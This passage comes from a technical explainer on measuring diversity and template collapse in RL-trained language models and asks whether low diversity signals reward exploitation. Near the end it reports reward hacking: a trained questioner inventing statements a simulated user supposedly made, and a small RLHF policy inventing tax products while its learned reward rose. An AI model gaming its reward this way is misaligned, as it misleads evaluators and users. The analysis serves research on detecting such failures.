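The score equals 1 if all the responses are identical and K if they are all unrelated. The eigenvalues for the right-hand column are 0.625, 0.125, 0.125 and 0.125, so its score is about 2.9. The left-hand column's score is about 1.4.

Karouzos and colleagues show how far diversity of wording can differ from diversity of meaning. They sampled 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, taken from different stages of training. The table compares the base model's stories with those of Think, a version trained to reason before answering.

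| Measure | Base model | Think |
|---|---|---|
| Length-adjusted distinct-n | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 6.9 | 2.6 |

By the first measure diversity more than tripled, and by the other two it fell by more than 60%. Think's stories were more varied in wording but more similar in content. Part of the rise in distinct-n may come from the base model getting stuck repeating itself within a story, which would lower its score because the measure pools n-grams from all 16 responses. Karouzos and colleagues point out that the agreement between the last two rows is weak confirmation because both use the same embeddings.

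An embedding can also place contradictory answers close together. On PRISM, a set of prompts that includes contested questions about values, Think's embedding diversity was 78% below the base model's. The researchers also used a classifier to judge whether each response supported or contradicted the others, on a scale where 0 means mutual agreement, 1 means neutrality and anything higher means contradiction on balance. Think scored 1.04, so its answers conflicted slightly on average even though their embeddings were close. The conflict could reflect either a range of opinions or inconsistency.

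The opposite error is also likely. Embeddings mostly reflect a text's topic, so a verbal tic such as OpenAI's goblins might hardly change them. Some embedding measures differ little between sources. When *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* cut news articles and summaries to equal lengths, a similarity score based on BERT embeddings stayed between 0.658 and 0.676 for every human and machine source.

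### Counting distinct answers

When responses have a clear final answer, it is simpler to group them by meaning and count the groups. Ye and colleagues did this with final answers to math problems. The dinner suggestions on the left contain one distinct dish, and those on the right contain four. For open-ended text, a person or another model must decide which responses belong together, and a judge that ignores style will group responses that share the same idea even if they are written very differently.

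A plain count gives a rare answer as much weight as a common one. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, instead calculate the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match:

C = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and 1/C is the effective number of choices. If a policy recommends lentil soup 70% of the time and three other dishes 10% each, C is 0.52 and the effective number is about 1.9, even though the policy recommends four dishes. To account for responses that are similar but not identical, Skobelev and colleagues replace the exact-match test with a similarity score between 0 and 1.

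None of these counts distinguishes a loss of good answers from a loss of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measure embedding diversity both over all responses and over only the correct ones. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, diversity across all responses fell from 0.411 in the base model to 0.093 in Instruct, a version trained to answer directly. Among correct responses it fell only from 0.123 to 0.091, so most of the lost variety came from wrong programs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, diversity fell nearly as much among correct responses (0.333 to 0.155) as among all responses (0.349 to 0.154).

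The correct-only figure covers only problems that a model solved at least twice in 16 attempts. A weak base model solves fewer problems, and probably easier ones, so the two models' figures cover different sets of problems.

### Pass@k

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. If n samples include c correct ones, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

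where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct responses out of 16, for example, pass@4 is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 73%.

Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Comparing it with accuracy on one attempt gives indirect evidence about variety, because extra attempts help only if they differ. Suppose one policy has an even chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have 50% accuracy on a single attempt, but with four attempts the first reaches 94% and the second stays at 50%.

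The pattern was similar on HumanEval, where Think scored higher than Instruct with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% against 98.2%).

Pass@k can't detect narrowing among correct solutions. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, every Olmo model had a pass@16 between 94% and 97%, even though the Vendi score fell from 2.1 for the base model to 1.3 for Think. Pass@k can also reward guessing. A policy that picks randomly among four options on every question has a pass@16 of 99%. If the checker accepts wrong answers, pass@k counts them as successes.

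### Separating the prompt from the variety

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, use an identity from information theory to separate two sources of variety that a pooled measure mixes together. Let X be the prompt and Z the response. Then

H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about a response Z drawn from the whole pool. H(Z|X), within-prompt diversity, is the uncertainty that remains once the prompt X is known. The difference, I(X;Z), is input dependence, the amount by which knowing the prompt reduces uncertainty about the response. Knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the prompt by the same amount.

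Suppose there are four equally likely prompts and three policies.

- The first has one fixed response for each prompt, different from the other three. All four responses are equally likely in the pool, so H(Z) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Knowing the prompt removes all uncertainty, so H(Z|X) is 0 and I(X;Z) is 2.
- The second ignores the prompt and picks evenly from the same four responses. H(Z) is still 2 bits, but knowing the prompt doesn't help, so H(Z|X) is 2 and I(X;Z) is 0.
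- The third gives the first policy's response half the time and an all-purpose template the other half. The template makes up half the pool and each of the other responses an eighth, which again gives an H(Z) of 2 bits. Knowing the prompt leaves an even choice between two responses, so H(Z|X) and I(X;Z) are both 1.

Pooled diversity is the same in all three cases. Within-prompt diversity differs among them, but it is misleading because the policy that ignores the prompt scores highest. Only input dependence falls as the template spreads.

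Wang, Gui and colleagues combine the two quantities into four regimes.

| Regime | H(Z\|X) | I(X;Z) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse reasoning | High | High | Several approaches to each problem, all specific to it |
| Template collapse | High | Low | A random pick from the same stock responses on every prompt |
| Compressed reasoning | Low | High | One fixed response per problem, different for each |
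| Low-entropy collapse | Low | Low | One fixed response to everything |

Template collapse is the regime that token entropy is most likely to miss. Its proposed cause is weak reward signals, which don't require a faulty grader. Zhao and colleagues' "Thought Process:" policy belongs in the last row.

The classification depends on what Z includes. In *RAGEN-2*, Z includes an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, so the measure could miss an agent that reasons differently about each task but always calls the same tool. Low input dependence can also be correct, such as when every question on a quiz has the answer "yes".

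### Estimating input dependence

Nobody can calculate I(X;Z) exactly for long responses, because that would mean adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Wang, Gui and colleagues estimate it by checking whether they can match each response to the prompt that produced it. The procedure reuses responses from training:

1. Take a batch of P prompts with G responses each. Their standard batch had 8 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, for 128 responses.
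2. Feed each response back through the model after its own prompt and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens.
3. Do the same after each of the other prompts in the batch. With 8 prompts, this gives 1,024 scores.
4. For each response, find the prompt with the highest score.
5. Calculate the share of responses for which the highest-scoring prompt is the true one.

If responses contain no information about their prompts, the true prompt ranks first by chance in 1/P of cases, where P is the number of prompts. That is 12.5% with 8 prompts and 1.56% with 64, so a share of 20% would be close to chance with 8 prompts and far above it with 64.

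A second version uses the size of the margin, which is a response's log-probability under its true prompt minus the log of its average probability across all P prompts. Suppose there are four prompts, and a response has a log-probability of −40 under its own prompt and below −55 under the other three. Its average probability is then almost exactly a quarter of its probability under its own prompt, and the margin is ln 4, or 2 bits. If all four log-probabilities are about −40, the margin is close to zero.

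The margin cannot exceed log₂ P, so a batch of 8 prompts can't show more than 3 bits of input dependence, however closely the responses follow their prompts. One specific detail may be enough to identify the prompt out of eight, so a template with a slot for the user's topic could pass the test. Stiennon and colleagues' over-optimised summaries would probably have passed too, because they still conveyed the gist of each post.

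Two other features complicate the estimate. Some versions in *RAGEN-2* divide the margin by response length, so the score can rise just because responses get shorter, as they did during training in all eight environments examined. In a task with several turns, X includes the agent's own earlier reasoning, so an agent that repeats its own phrases could make the true context easy to recognise even while ignoring the task. *RAGEN-2* also tests versions restricted to the first turn, which avoid this problem.

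### How well the estimate tracks success

Wang, Gui and colleagues calculated each measure's Spearman correlation with task success across training runs. This correlation compares rankings and is 1 for identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed order. The runs varied the KL penalty, the entropy bonus and a filter that drops prompts whose responses all earn similar rewards. The best-performing estimate of input dependence had a correlation of +0.39, while entropy measures ranged from −0.14 to −0.11.

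A correlation of 0.39 is moderate at best. Its square suggests that input dependence accounts for about 15% of the variation in the ranking of runs, compared with 1% to 2% for entropy. The negative sign on entropy means little by itself, because it takes about 200 runs to distinguish a correlation of −0.14 from zero at the usual 5% level, whereas a correlation of 0.39 takes about 26. The 0.39 is also the best of a group of related estimates, so it probably overstates the true correlation.

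The filter may explain some of the correlation, because it tended to raise both success and input dependence. In individual runs on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets, the two can be only loosely related.

| Prompts kept for training | Best success rate | Responses matched to the right prompt | Reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17% | 54% | 2.76 |
| Those with most of the reward variance | 38% | 84% | 1.64 |
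| Those with at least a fifth of the highest variance | 45% | 36% | 3.01 |
| Selected by response length | 16% | 91% | 1.65 |

The most successful run had the lowest input dependence, and the least successful had the highest. Ranking the runs by entropy doesn't match their order of success either.

The timing is stronger evidence for the estimate. Without the filter, input dependence fell well before task success did, while entropy stayed high. A developer could treat such a fall as an early warning and read some outputs. But the correlations are with task success, and a policy can fail without exploiting its reward, so they don't show how well the estimate detects reward exploitation.

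### Temperature and other sampling settings

Most measures depend on how the researcher samples the responses. Sampling at temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so a temperature below 1 favours tokens that were already likely. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, sampling at T = 0.6 reduces the less likely one to about 2.5% of samples, even though the model hasn't changed.

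Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, is the extreme case of low-temperature sampling. When Shaib and colleagues had OLMo-7B write repeatedly from an empty prompt, the compression ratio of the part-of-speech tags was 5.81 with ordinary sampling and 702.8 with greedy decoding, presumably because the model wrote the same text every time. Temperature has much less effect on some templates. Between 95.8% and 97.8% of OLMo's summaries of film reviews contained a six-tag template under every setting tried.

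Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended setting for the base model is 1.0. The lower temperature reduced the base model's embedding diversity by 11% on average and its length-adjusted distinct-n by 18%. Those effects are small compared with the 62% difference in embedding diversity between the base model and the first stage of Think, so temperature can't explain the main result. But it could easily explain a 10% difference between two models that different teams sampled at different temperatures.

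### Length and sample size

Longer texts look more repetitive on most word-based measures. In *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity*, full news articles averaged 452 words and had a compression ratio of 2.615, while their first three sentences had a ratio of 2.369. GPT-4's summaries of the same articles averaged 55 words and had a ratio of 2.361, so they seemed more diverse than the full articles. After the researchers cut every text to the length of the shortest one for that story, GPT-4's ratio was slightly higher than the articles', at 2.287 against 2.268. The cut also made Llama-2 the most repetitive model instead of StableLM.

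Cutting texts to equal length removes whatever comes at the end. *SPA* discards texts shorter than 100 words and cuts the rest to exactly 100. This is reasonable for comparing rewritten articles, but on a chatbot's longer replies it would delete the closing offer of further help that a developer might be looking for.

Counts of distinct answers grow with the number of samples. For the policy that recommends lentil soup 70% of the time and three other dishes 10% each, four samples contain about 2.0 different dishes on average, and sixteen contain about 3.4. A team that drew more samples would therefore report more diversity from the same policy. The share of matching pairs avoids this bias. Its expected value is the collision probability, 0.52, for any sample of two or more, although a small sample still gives a noisy estimate.

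### What to compare with

A diversity score says little until there is a standard for how much variety a task should have. Skobelev and colleagues divide the model's collision probability by that of a target distribution, such as answers from real people:

R = C(model) / C(target)

A ratio above 1 means the model's outputs are more repetitive than the target, and a ratio below 1 means they are less repetitive. If a task has one correct date format and the model always uses it, both collision probabilities are 1 and so is R. If the target spreads dinner suggestions evenly over ten dishes and the model recommends lentil soup 90% of the time and a second dish the other 10%, R is 8.2. Raw repetition is high in both cases, but only the second model is less varied than its target.

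With this measure, the researchers found both too much and too little repetition. Before fine-tuning, three of the four models they tested on opinion surveys had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they repeated answers more than the human respondents did. On programming problems, where the target was a set of accepted human solutions, the same four models had ratios from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on samples from the target moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides.

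When researchers have no target distribution, they usually compare the model with an earlier version of itself, and the choice of version can reverse the conclusion. Think finished training with only 38% of the base model's embedding diversity, but almost all of the loss happened before reinforcement learning, which recovered about 4 percentage points. Comparing only with the base model could therefore wrongly suggest that reinforcement learning reduced diversity. To find out how a reward changed a policy's diversity, a developer needs to compare the policy with the checkpoint from just before training on that reward began.

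## What else makes outputs templated?

A model may repeat itself before any grader has scored it, for example because it learned to imitate a narrow set of examples. Repetition can also come from raters who prefer familiar wording, or from a reward that rarely distinguishes good responses from bad ones. Some of these causes are harmless and others do as much damage as an exploit, but none requires a grader that accepts failed work.

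### Losses before reinforcement learning

The Olmo 3 models went through up to three stages of training after the base model. The first was supervised fine-tuning. The second was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trained them on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more probable, without a separate reward model. The third was reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty. Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding diversity after each stage and averaged it over 15 tasks. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

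| Version | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (average of six models) | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

Think lost most of its variety by imitating about 2.3 million worked answers from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct started from the fine-tuned Think model and then imitated about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This second round restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so fine-tuning can also widen a model's outputs. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the breadth of the data. But Instruct's examples also include calls to software tools and leave out the written reasoning, and no run changed only the number of models imitated.

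Fine-tuning on examples involves no reward, so a template that appears at this stage can't be exploiting the grader used later. But it could have begun as an exploit in another model's training. DeepSeek-R1 had already been through reinforcement learning, and a student model that copies a teacher's answers also copies any habits the teacher learned from its own grader. The goblin references in OpenAI's models spread from one model to another through fine-tuning data in much the same way.

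The answer format might also reduce variety, because Think writes out its reasoning before it replies. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the Think models answer without reasoning, and they conclude that variety did not return. Their figures support this for most tasks, but not for summaries. For summaries of Reddit posts, the final model's diversity doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse, beating human-written references 12.5% of the time instead of 38.2%, so at least some of the recovered variety probably came from bad summarising.

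### When a correct reward narrows the answers

Reinforcement learning did cause one large drop. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, Instruct's diversity rose during DPO by 21% of the base model's diversity, then fell by 37% during reinforcement learning. The policy was settling on fewer ways of reaching the right answer. Accuracy rose from 77% to 80%, but the benign explanation that the policy was making fewer mistakes doesn't account for the drop, because diversity fell by 0.063 among correct responses alone, the same amount as among all responses.

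This is still close to benign. Any valid solution will do for a pupil who needs the answer to a school arithmetic problem, and the chance of getting at least one right answer in 16 attempts fell only slightly, from 96.2% to 95.2%. Karouzos and colleagues did not look for reward exploitation, but accuracy against an answer key rose, whereas an exploit would lower it.

In other cases, reinforcement learning made outputs more varied. Think regained 11% of the base model's diversity on one set of news summaries and 9% on HumanEval's programming problems. The RL-Zero model rewarded for following format instructions is a clearer case. Its compliance on IFEval rose from 44.7% to 59.7%, while diversity among its correct responses rose from 0.333 to 0.371. One RL-Zero model trained on code kept 88% of its diversity on average across tasks, compared with 99% for the format-trained model. Karouzos and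 colleagues suggest that narrower rewards leave fewer acceptable responses, but a second code-trained model, trained for longer, kept more diversity than the first on most tasks. RL-Zero's high average may partly reflect how little its models learned, since they solved between 50% and 61% of the GSM8K problems, while Think solved 93%.

For the whole of training, removing mistakes explains a share of the lost variety that depends heavily on the task. The share is

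1 − (fall in diversity among correct responses) / (fall among all responses)

and Karouzos and colleagues' measurements give these values for the final Instruct model compared with the base model:

| Task | Share of the loss due to removing wrong responses |
|---|---|
| HumanEval (programs) | 90% |
| MATH geometry | 40% |
| MBPP (programs) | 38% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 35% |
| MATH algebra | 30% |
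| IFEval (format instructions) | 9% |

Karouzos and colleagues write that 38% of the MBPP loss is genuine narrowing, but in their measurements 38% is the share that comes from removing errors. Results also differ greatly between the two sets of programming problems, so "code" is too broad a category for a rule of thumb.

Whether the rest of each loss in diversity matters depends on the task. A model doesn't need five ways to add two fractions, but readers want stories to vary. Think's stories beat the base model's in 97% of comparisons judged by GPT-4.1-mini, even though their embedding diversity had fallen by 63%. If those judgments are right, each story improved while the collection became more formulaic, which is non-exploit collapse. On PRISM's contested questions about values, a similar loss could leave users with one perspective where people reasonably hold several.

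### Entropy loss and over-long fine-tuning

Learning something lowers entropy. Suppose a policy gives each of four answers with equal probability, which is an entropy of 2 bits, and one of the answers is right. If correct rewards raise the right answer to 97% and leave 1% for each of the others, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits. A developer watching only the entropy curve would see it fall by almost nine tenths because the policy had learned the right answer.

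The trouble starts when a policy becomes predictable before it has learned the task. GRPO learns from differences between the rewards in a group, and a policy that repeats itself produces few of them. If each of g responses independently has a probability p of earning 1 and otherwise earns 0, the expected variance of the group's rewards is

p(1 − p)(g − 1)/g

and the probability that all the rewards are identical is

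pᵍ + (1 − p)ᵍ

With groups of eight, more than half the groups carry no signal when p is below 8.3% or above 91.7%, though above 91.7% the policy has little left to learn.

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested whether too much supervised fine-tuning leads a policy into this trap. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on worked solutions to 5,000 programming problems and saved it after different numbers of passes through the data. They then trained each saved model with the same 400 steps of GRPO, rewarding it only when its program passed every test. They measured entropy only at the first token of the response, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

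| Passes through the data | Entropy before GRPO | Accuracy on one attempt before GRPO | Best pass@10 during GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The model that looked best before reinforcement learning did worst during it. Aphale and Liu attribute this to a loop in which low entropy leads to near-identical responses, which earn identical rewards and leave the policy with nothing to learn from. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned model solved only 2% of problems per attempt by step 200. At that rate, about 85% of groups would provide no learning signal. Adding a KL penalty did not solve the problem.

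Extra fine-tuning cut the entropy of a larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, from 0.399 to 0.185, but its best pass@10 stayed between 86% and 89%. The model started out solving at least 35% of problems per attempt, far above the 8.3% threshold, so low entropy did harm only where success was also rare.

The loop explains why a failing policy can't recover, but it explains less well why the policy began to fail. The most heavily fine-tuned Qwen model dropped from about 19% accuracy to 8.5% in the first 50 steps, and making responses nearly identical doesn't by itself make them less accurate. In a larger sample taken before and after GRPO, pass@10 also fell for every Qwen model, by 1.7 to 14.8 percentage points. The model at 1.9 passes fell least, although it didn't have the highest entropy. Something in this training recipe hurt the small model even when it had ample variety.

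The decline doesn't look like exploitation, whatever started it. A policy exploiting a flaw in the tests would have kept receiving rewards, but in Aphale and Liu's account, their policy received so few that training stalled. Looking for faulty tests would therefore have been a poor first response to the collapse.

### Prompts that teach the policy nothing

A similar shortage of signal can produce templates without a fall in entropy. Wang, Gui and colleagues propose this as the cause of template collapse in *RAGEN-2*, where an agent's reasoning stays varied on each prompt but stops depending on which prompt it received. For G responses to a prompt x, with rewards R₁ to R_G, the part of the update that comes from the reward is

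g_task = (1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|x)

where Aᵢ is response i's reward minus the group's average, and ∇log π(yᵢ|x) is the change in parameters that would most quickly make that response more probable. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits an average of products to the product of the two root mean squares. The root mean square of the Aᵢ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so

‖g_task‖ ≤ C · √Var(R|x)

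where C is the root mean square size of the ∇log π terms. When every response to a prompt earns about the same, this part of the update is close to zero. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus don't depend on the rewards, so they keep acting at full strength. Wang, Gui and colleagues argue that these two terms treat every prompt alike and gradually wear away what distinguishes the responses to one prompt from the responses to another.

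When Wang, Gui and colleagues sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance, the reward's part of the update grew with the variance, while the part from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed flat. This fits the account, but the bound applies only if training doesn't rescale the Aᵢ. GRPO usually divides them by the standard deviation, which removes the limit, so a prompt with almost no variance can still produce a large update in a nearly random direction. The researchers observed sizeable updates of this uninformative kind.

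The role they give the KL penalty is less convincing. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference model's responses to the same prompt, and those responses depend on the prompt. An entropy bonus is a more likely cause, since the most random policy possible would ignore its input. In their experiments, changing the strength of either term affected entropy more than input dependence.

They also trained four policies on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle. Each policy learned from a different quarter of the prompts, ranked by reward variance.

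| Prompts used | Reward variance | Success rate | Input-dependence estimate | Reasoning entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Wang, Gui and colleagues describe success as falling steadily from the top quarter to the bottom, but it was higher in the bottom quarter than in the third, and the variance ranges of those two quarters overlap. The gap between the upper and lower halves is large, but it would be expected even if the KL penalty and entropy bonus played no part, because a policy learns little from prompts on which it always earns the same reward. The drop in input dependence is better evidence for their account. Repeating the comparison with both terms switched off would show whether the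 terms cause that drop.

The proposed remedy is to rank each batch's prompts by reward variance and train only on the top prompts that together account for 90% of the total. On Sokoban, this kept an average of 3.2 prompts out of 8. The success rate rose from 12.9% to 23.6%, and the input-dependence estimate from 0.83 to 1.80. Across 40 combinations of task, model and training method, filtering raised the best success rate in 30, left it unchanged in 2 and lowered it in 8. Filtering works when prompts differ a lot in reward variance. In one run on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, the prompts had similar variance, and filtering lowered success by 5 percentage points because it discarded useful data more or less at random.

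A second kind of filter kept every prompt but used only half of the responses to each, the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Success on Sokoban rose to 16.8% while input dependence fell to 0.20, so the agent got better at the puzzle even as its reasoning became more templated. Wang, Gui and colleagues suggest that picking extremes exaggerates noise in prompts that had little real variance.

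All of this can happen without a flaw in the reward. In Sokoban, the reward can be correct on every attempt and still provide no learning signal on a prompt where every attempt fails. The resulting template is harmful because the agent no longer responds to the puzzle in front of it, but an audit of the grader would find no errors.

### An assistant that asks everyone the same questions

A reward given only at the end of a conversation can have a similar effect. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, Bose, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out how a user likes things explained. The model asked a simulated user five questions and predicted that user's preferences, and GPT-4.1 then wrote an answer based on the prediction. The reward depended only on how well the answer suited the user.

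To measure how much the questions depended on the user, the researchers compared pairs of users who had replied differently to the same question and counted how often the model's next question differed. On mathematics problems, it differed 29% of the time before training and never after training, so every user got the same questions. On the other three subjects, the trained model changed its next question 21% to 28% of the time. In one medical example, eight users with entirely different preferences got the same first three questions, and in each conversation the user had no strong preference on four of the five questions.

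Training a model that asked fixed questions raised its score on mathematics problems from 29.1 to 76.2, on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user. But a method that asked no questions and assumed everyone had average preferences scored 74.3, and it beat the trained model on the other three subjects. The model had mostly learned what people like on average, so its questions took up users' time for little or no benefit.

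Bose and colleagues blame the sparse reward, which doesn't show which of the five questions helped. Their own method gets feedback on each preference and adapts 39% to 62% of the time, but it is a small statistical model rather than a language model, so the two systems differ in more than feedback. They did find an exploit in the sparse-reward system. When the simulated user elaborated on each reply, the policy invented things the user had supposedly said earlier, and the simulator accepted them. The repeated questions and the invented statements came from the same training method, but only the invented statements involved tricking the evaluation.

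### Raters who prefer familiar text

Preference data can narrow a model's outputs even if the reward model learns from it perfectly. Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the prompting method Verbalized Sampling in 2025, found that people tend to prefer text to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. This is called typicality bias. Skobelev and colleagues point out that a perfectly estimated preference reward can preserve this bias, and that more data of the same kind doesn't remove it.

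A small calculation shows how much such a bias could matter. Suppose raters' scores reflect a response's real quality q(y) plus a bonus for familiarity:

r(y) = q(y) + α log π_ref(y)

Under a KL penalty, the best policy for this reward raises each reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. If the reference model gives one of two equally good answers nine times as often as the other, the odds stay at 9:1 for any β when there is no familiarity bonus. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2 and the odds become 81:1. Halving β makes them 729:1, so even a small familiarity bonus can make the policy give the more common answer almost every time.

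Whether a policy that benefits from raters' preference for familiar wording is exploiting its reward depends on what the reward model is supposed to measure. If it is supposed to predict what raters prefer, then rewarding familiar wording is not an error, and a gold check with more raters of the same kind would give the same result. Familiar wording may also be a merit, since it is easier to read. But developers usually collect preferences as a proxy for quality, and a bonus unrelated to correctness looks like a flaw in that proxy.

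Whether a templated response exploits the reward seems to depend on whether a better-informed reader of the same response would withdraw the bonus. For example, when a medical question describes unusual symptoms, a reply that gives the most common diagnosis may sound right to a lay rater, but a specialist would mark it down. A policy that learns to give such replies is earning reward for being wrong. By contrast, a critic who read one story with a well-worn plot might agree that it was pleasant, and would object only after the tenth story with the same plot. This is non-exploit collapse, and a more accurate reward model would not prevent it.

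Verbalized Sampling is meant to restore variety without retraining the model. The user asks for several responses in one prompt, each with a probability, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the method with a request for five jokes about coffee. The guide attributes mode collapse to typicality bias, which can cause it without any reward exploitation, but its advice on monitoring equates low entropy with "repetitive, reward-hacked responses". Someone who followed that advice would look for a grader error even though, by the guide's own explanation, mode collapse can happen without one.

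### Elias, the lighthouse keeper

When current models are asked for a story without much direction, they fairly often write about somebody called Elias, who may well keep a lighthouse. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, traced this pattern in OLMo 3, whose training data are public. They searched the 78,958 stories in the model's post-training data for 11 unusual words typical of such stories, and about 3,053 (3.8%) contained at least one. Those stories made up fewer than one in a million of all the documents OLMo 3 trained on, yet they had an outsized influence on what the model wrote.

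So the model was reproducing a rare pattern in its data, not the most common one, and something must have amplified it. Hamilton and Mimno raise the possibility that training for safety favours the most inoffensive stories, which a story about a lonely lighthouse keeper could well be, but they leave that for future work. A reward could still have amplified the pattern, even though they found the documents. Where the post-training data contained pairs of accepted and rejected responses, they counted the accepted one, so preference training may have reinforced some of the lighthouse stories.

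Character names suggest that training documents have more influence on which template a model uses than on whether it uses one. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models in four languages. In ordinary use, two characters picked at random from a model's stories had the same first name 7.3% of the time on average. Banning the most overused names led the models to overuse others, and the share of names found among real people fell by more than half. If OLMo 3 had never seen the name Elias, it might have given its lighthouse keeper a different name.

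The models could still produce other names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had them write each story with blanks for the names, then propose several sets of names with probabilities, and the program drew one set at random. This method alone cut the repetition by 89%. Adding a running count of the names already used lowered the chance of a match to 0.4%. Since none of this required retraining, much of the concentration must arise when the model makes a single choice.

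Developers can use *OLMoTrace* (2025) to look for a template's origins. The tool finds passages of a model's output that appear word for word in its training data. In one demonstration, it matched "I'm going on an adventure", from a story in the style of Tolkien, to a piece of fan fiction about hobbits. A match shows that the phrase was available before reinforcement learning began, but not that the model learned it from that document. The grader may still have contributed to the template, since a reward can only reinforce phrases that the policy already produces.

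### The wrong culprit for text-davinci-002

Janus blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's stock answers before learning that OpenAI hadn't trained the model that way. *Mysteries of mode collapse* explains why the inference was reasonable. Ordinary language-model training teaches a model to match the uncertainty in its data, so near-total confidence in one reply was unexpected, and reinforcement learning was known to reduce entropy.

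Janus had first considered a simpler explanation, that the fine-tuning examples contained a diplomatic answer to controversial questions and the model had learned it too well. Janus gave up this idea after asking for comic stories about a lawyer hired by LaMDA, a Google chatbot. The narrator kept leaving almost as soon as the story began, and the fine-tuning data were unlikely to contain anything similar. Later tests weakened that argument, because the narrator often left early in the older model davinci's stories too.

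Other evidence in the post had suggested a cause other than the reward. Asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its choices fairly evenly. Janus remarked that RLHF was unlikely to have encouraged this directly, since raters have no obvious reason to prefer 97. The preference weakened when the prompt made the model imitate a Python interpreter, so it depended on the context of the question.

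Newer models have the same difficulty. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when every option should have been equally likely, models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the top option's log-probability was more than 14 nats above its rival's, making it over a million times as probable. Raising the temperature to 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. The paper traces the problem to instruction tuning. The problem harms research that uses a model to simulate survey respondents, because a thousand simulated people may all give the same answer.

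OpenAI had said publicly that its deployed models used the same human feedback as its RLHF research but a "similar but slightly different training method". It actually trained text-davinci-002 by fine-tuning on highly rated samples, which has some of the effects of a reward. Suppose 20% of a model's samples are noncommittal replies, and raters approve 60% of those and 20% of everything else. If the next model imitates only the approved samples, 43% of what it imitates is noncommittal, and a second round of the same selection raises that to 69%.

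The corrected history therefore rules out reinforcement learning as an explanation, but not human ratings. Raters may have been right to prefer the noncommittal replies, but if they approved them only because they sounded careful, errors in the ratings shaped the model without any reinforcement learning. Finding out which happened would require assessing the same replies more carefully, because the training method alone doesn't show whether the ratings were right.

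## How often does low diversity miss exploitation or raise a false alarm?

The closest measurement comes from a small experiment with a detector that combined diversity with several other signals. The detector caught about four in five exploits, but five out of six of its alarms were false. It also treated responses with a more varied vocabulary as more likely to lead to exploitation, the opposite of what we would expect if low diversity were a warning sign. Other studies don't give error rates, but they describe exploits with no common template and runs in which entropy rose as the policy got worse.

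### A detector for exploits that haven't happened yet

In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) studied policies about the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The training methods included DPO and PPO with KL penalties of different strengths. Abahana compared each policy's responses to the same 64 prompts at consecutive checkpoints, which gave 1,920 before-and-after pairs. In 127 pairs (6.6%), the learned reward rose while a helpfulness score from Anthropic's Claude fell, which Abahana counted as reward exploitation.

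One of them was a request for advice about tax software. The earlier response named H&R Block and TurboTax, while the later one described "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The learned reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, and Claude's score fell from 6 to 2 out of 10. The later response is worse because the products in it are made up, and a search for stock phrases wouldn't detect that.

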